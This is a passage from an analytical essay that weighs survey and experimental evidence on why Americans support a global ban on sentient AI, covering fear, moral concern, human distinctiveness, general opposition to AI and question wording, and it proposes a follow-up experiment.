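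In the 2024 comparison of recruitment methods, the Prolific respondents felt less threatened by AI than the main sample and were less supportive of bans, but they also showed less moral concern for AIs. This result also does not fit a simple trade-off between fear and concern. Some people may take sentient AI more seriously, and so be both more afraid of it and more concerned for it. Some may also tend to agree with survey statements in general. Either tendency could make fear and concern rise and fall together across groups, even if fear reduces concern within a given person.

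## Other motives and the limits of the questions

Someone could support the ban without expecting AI to hurt anyone and without caring what happens to the AI. They might want to keep some things uniquely human, or dislike advanced AI in general and support any restriction they are asked about. The wording of the questions may also account for some of the measured support.

### Keeping humans distinct

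In the main 2023 wave, 67.8% of respondents with an opinion supported a ban on robot-human hybrids and 65.8% supported one on AI-enhanced humans, compared with 61.5% for the ban on AI sentience. The first two bans have little to do with AI suffering, and an enhanced human isn't an obvious danger to anyone else. But all three technologies blur the line between people and machines.

People also tended to answer the three questions alike. The ban index has a Cronbach's alpha of .87. If the answers vary by similar amounts, alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄), where k is the number of questions and r̄ is the average correlation between them, so the average correlation is about .69. The ban index and perceived threat correlate at only .47. The question about cyborgs may therefore be a better predictor of whether someone wants to ban sentient AI than perceived threat is.

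Some of this similarity must come from the wording, since all three statements begin "I support a global ban on the development of". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* allows a partial check. Its questions on banning sentient AI, smarter-than-human AI and large data centres have an alpha of .79, which implies an average correlation of about .56. Opinions on sentient AI may therefore be closer to opinions on altering humans than to opinions on powerful AI. This is only weak evidence, because the two figures come from different surveys and each is an average over three pairs of questions.

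Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, which endanger people's safety, jobs or resources, from identity threats, which endanger what makes a group distinct. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) measured both in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, which surveyed 300 Americans and analyzed responses from 283 of them. One statement about realistic threat was that robots are causing more job losses, and one about identity threat was that advances in robotics challenge "the very essence of what it means to be human".

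Neither realistic threat nor identity threat strongly predicted moral consideration for AIs. With other traits and beliefs held fixed, neither significantly predicted whether people thought fairness applies to AIs (β = .06 for realistic threat and .01 for identity threat, where higher scores mean excluding AIs). People who felt more identity threat expected future AIs to have slightly more of a mind (β = .13), but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pauketat and Anthis also looked for curved relationships, found some for identity threat but none for realistic threat, and concluded that there was no clear pattern.

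In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and colleagues give more weight to the curved relationships, citing them as some evidence that people who feel a moderate identity threat are more supportive of AI rights. That is possible, because an AI has to seem somewhat human before it can threaten human uniqueness. But the 2022 survey had no question about bans, so it cannot show whether identity threat makes people support them.

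Its measure of identity threat was also poor. Even after the researchers dropped one of the four statements, alpha was only .50, which implies that answers to the other three correlated at about .25 on average. Unreliable measurement makes correlations look weaker. If identity threat were as closely related to support for bans as perceived threat is, at .47, this scale would show a correlation of only about .33.

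Other research suggests that people can turn against a technology when it threatens their sense that humans are distinctive. Pauketat and colleagues cite studies in which human-like robots, and robots that outperform people, increased both perceived threat and opposition to robotics development. But robots that outperform people can also threaten their jobs, so a threat to human identity may not explain all of the opposition.

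The AIMS data contain some evidence against a related motive, the wish to keep humans in charge. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that the belief that AI should be subservient to humans was not clearly related to a cluster of attitudes that included support for the bans. People who support the bans to protect humanity's position would presumably also want AI to be subservient. Still, someone can want humans to remain special without wanting subservient AI.

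The survey's definition of sentience is another problem for this explanation. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) discusses research suggesting that people feel more threatened when nonhumans have capacities that seem uniquely human than when they have capacities that animals share, such as feeling pain. Chickens are presumably sentient by the survey's definition, so anyone who took it literally had little reason to see sentient AI as a threat to human uniqueness.

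However, people may not have taken it literally. In pilot studies for the same paper, 124 people defined sentience in their own words and another 100 ranked the capacities they associated with it. Emotions, pain and pleasure were prominent, but so were self-awareness, free will and human-like intelligence. A respondent who understood sentience this way could see sentient AI as a rival to humans in what matters most about being human.

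### Opposition to advanced AI in general

Another possibility is that people want AI to slow down and will support almost any policy that seems likely to do that. The 2023 survey results, including some from *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, are broadly what we would expect if this were true.

| Policy | Support in the main 2023 wave | Support in the 2023 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72% |
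| Ban on AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71% |
| Regulation that slows AI development | – | 71% |
| Ban on AI sentience | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Six-month pause on some AI development | – | 69.1% |
| Ban on the largest data centres | – | 64.4% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | – | 62.9% |

Support for the policies in the supplement varies by only about nine points, although they range from a short pause to permanent worldwide bans. For example, a six-month pause and a global ban on sentient AI were almost equally popular. Many people may have been expressing a general attitude to AI rather than weighing each policy.

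General opposition probably doesn't explain all the support. In the supplement, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow, and the rest were unsure. If about 17% had no opinion on the sentience ban, as in 2021, then roughly 58% of all respondents supported it. At least one supporter in seven therefore did not say that AI development was too fast. These people may have objected to sentience in particular.

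In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there was optimism about scientific advances. Pauketat and colleagues had come to a similar view of the public in 2023, when excitement and awe were the strongest positive emotions people felt towards AI.

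A ban on sentience is compatible with this attitude, because people can give up sentient AI and still have AI that diagnoses diseases. But the AIMS ban question had no option for slowing down. Some people who chose "somewhat agree" might have chosen a slower pace over a ban if the survey had offered both.

### How the questions affect the answers

People's tendency to agree with statements could inflate both support for the ban and its link with perceived risk. The supplement's two statements about regulation to slow AI give a rough idea of how much. The supportive statement drew 71% agreement and the opposing one 37%, which implies 63% support. True support is probably between 63% and 71%. If it is halfway, at 67%, the positive wording added about four points.

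If wording raised support for the ban on sentience by as much, correcting for it would lower support from 61.5% to about 57% in the main 2023 wave and from 57.7% to about 54% in 2021. Both figures are still majorities of those with an opinion, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflates support but doesn't explain the majority.

Answers to the supplement's questions about a six-month pause also suggest that the effect is modest. The questions came from the polling company YouGov and asked whether people supported or opposed a pause, which leaves less room for habitual agreement. Support was 69.1% in one version and 65.9% in another that reversed the wording.

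Pauketat and Anthis (2022) expected people who would campaign for AI rights to be less willing to sign a petition protecting people from harmful robots, but found them more willing. They suggest that the mix of statements for and against robots may have confused respondents. Another possibility is that some people are sincerely concerned about both humans and AIs, in which case asking whether fear or concern motivates them is too simple.

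Unfamiliar terms add to the uncertainty. In the supplement, 34% of people said artificial general intelligence already existed, and 24% said the same of artificial superintelligence. The researchers had deliberately left both terms undefined. About a quarter of the public seems to have believed in 2023 that AI far beyond human ability already existed, so it is hard to know what people who backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI thought they were supporting.

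The wording of the question about sentience also implies that sentient AI is possible and does not exist yet. People who thought it impossible would give up nothing under a ban, so they may have agreed as an easy way to express disapproval of AI. In the main 2024 sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed. Supporters in that group may have wanted to stop companies from developing the chatbots people already use, which is a different policy from a precaution against future machines.

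Fear explains only part of the difference in support for bans between survey panels. In 2024, Prolific users scored about 0.3 points lower than the main sample on both the ban index and perceived threat. Support for bans tends to rise by a little less than half a point for each one-point rise in perceived threat, so lower fear would account for less than half of the gap in support.

The level of support for bans depends on who answers, but its correlation with perceived threat seems fairly stable across both kinds of panel. It was between .45 and .58 in the four Prolific samples that Pauketat and colleagues recruited for their experiments, and .47 in the pooled AIMS data.

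### Experiments on autonomy and sentience

These experiments provide better evidence about causes than the surveys can, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read. The 2,702 participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". Some read that it was autonomous and could turn itself on and change its own goals, while others read that it could do neither. The researchers also varied whether they described Corion as having feelings and senses. Participants then answered the AIMS questions about threat and bans, which concern AI in general.

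The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, which produced four versions of Corion. The fourth also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived threat | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived threat | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
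|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Increase | No significant effect | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | Increase | Increase |
| 3 | 741 | Increase | No significant effect | No significant effect | Decrease |
| 4 | 1,451 | Increase | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The experiments were too small for the autonomy results to count convincingly against the fear explanation. Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful without significantly increasing their support for bans, but the fear explanation predicts only a small increase. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived threat by 0.28 standard deviations. Threat and support correlated at .51, so even if that whole correlation were causal, support would rise by only about 0.14. The observed rise was 0.12, which was close to that prediction but not statistically significant. In the third and fourth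 experiments, the predicted increases were smaller still, at roughly 0.11 and 0.06.

The results for sentience fit less well with the idea that people want a ban for the AI's sake. In the third and fourth experiments, reading that Corion was sentient increased concern for the treatment of AIs by about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. If that concern made people want bans, support for them should have risen too, but it fell slightly in one experiment and stayed the same in the other.

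However, Corion's life was fairly pleasant. The sentient version felt "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze and stayed content for a long time. In the second experiment, participants also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, but this is much milder than the suffering that worries Metzinger. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create machines that suffer might therefore not object to creating Corion.

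The second experiment was the only one in which sentience increased support for bans. Participants had no information about Corion's autonomy, but those who read about its feelings also rated it as much more autonomous. When later participants were told separately whether it was autonomous, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may frighten people mainly because they assume a machine with feelings also acts on its own. They also say changes in the news after ChatGPT's release may explain the different results. If they are right about autonomy, some respondents to the AIMS surveys may have feared sentient AI because they assumed it was autonomous, although the definition they were given didn't mention autonomy.

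### An experiment that would separate the motives

A more direct test would vary how dangerous a sentient AI is and whether it suffers. Each participant would read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an AI capable of happiness and suffering. The AI would be either safe or dangerous to people, and either likely to suffer or likely to be content. Researchers would then ask participants whether they support a global ban on developing AIs like the one described. The question would be about AIs like that one, rather than AI in general, because people's views of a single assistant may have little effect on their opinions about AI as a whole.

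| Main reason for supporting a ban | Safe and content | Safe and suffering | Dangerous and content | Dangerous and suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of harm to humans | Low | Low | High | High |
| Concern for the AI | Low | High | Low | High |
| Keeping humans distinct | High | High | High | High |
| General opposition to advanced AI | High | High | High | High |
| Habit of agreeing | High | High | High | High |

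The size of each effect would show how much each motive matters. If 70% of people supported banning the dangerous versions and 40% supported banning the safe ones, whether or not the AI suffered, fear would clearly matter and concern would not. Support for banning the safe and content AI would suggest other motives, because neither fear nor concern gives people much reason to ban it.

The four versions cannot separate the last three explanations, which all predict equally high support in every version. A fifth version could describe a safe AI with no feelings. If people mainly want to keep sentience for humans and animals, support for a ban should drop sharply in this version. General opposition to AI or a habit of agreeing would keep it high. Half the participants could also rate a statement opposing the ban, so that habitual agreement no longer counts as support.

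Fear and concern might also affect each other. Theories of typecasting and dehumanisation both predict that people struggle to sympathise with something threatening. If so, an AI's suffering should increase support for a ban more when the AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

People may see a suffering AI as dangerous because they expect it to resent its makers. The description of the safe version would therefore have to make clear that the AI cannot act on its feelings, and participants would need to rate how dangerous they found it. Otherwise, fear of revenge could increase support for a ban and be mistaken for compassion.

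The experiment would also show only how people respond when a description mentions danger or suffering. Respondents to the AIMS question may have had neither in mind. To find out, researchers could ask another group the original question without any description, then ask why they answered as they did and how dangerous or unhappy they imagined the AI to be. People do not always know their own reasons, and some may give whichever sounds most respectable, so their explanations would be most useful alongside the experimental results.

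With about 800 people across the four main versions, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Testing whether danger changes the effect of suffering by the same amount would need about 3,200 people, more than twice as many as in the largest Corion experiment.
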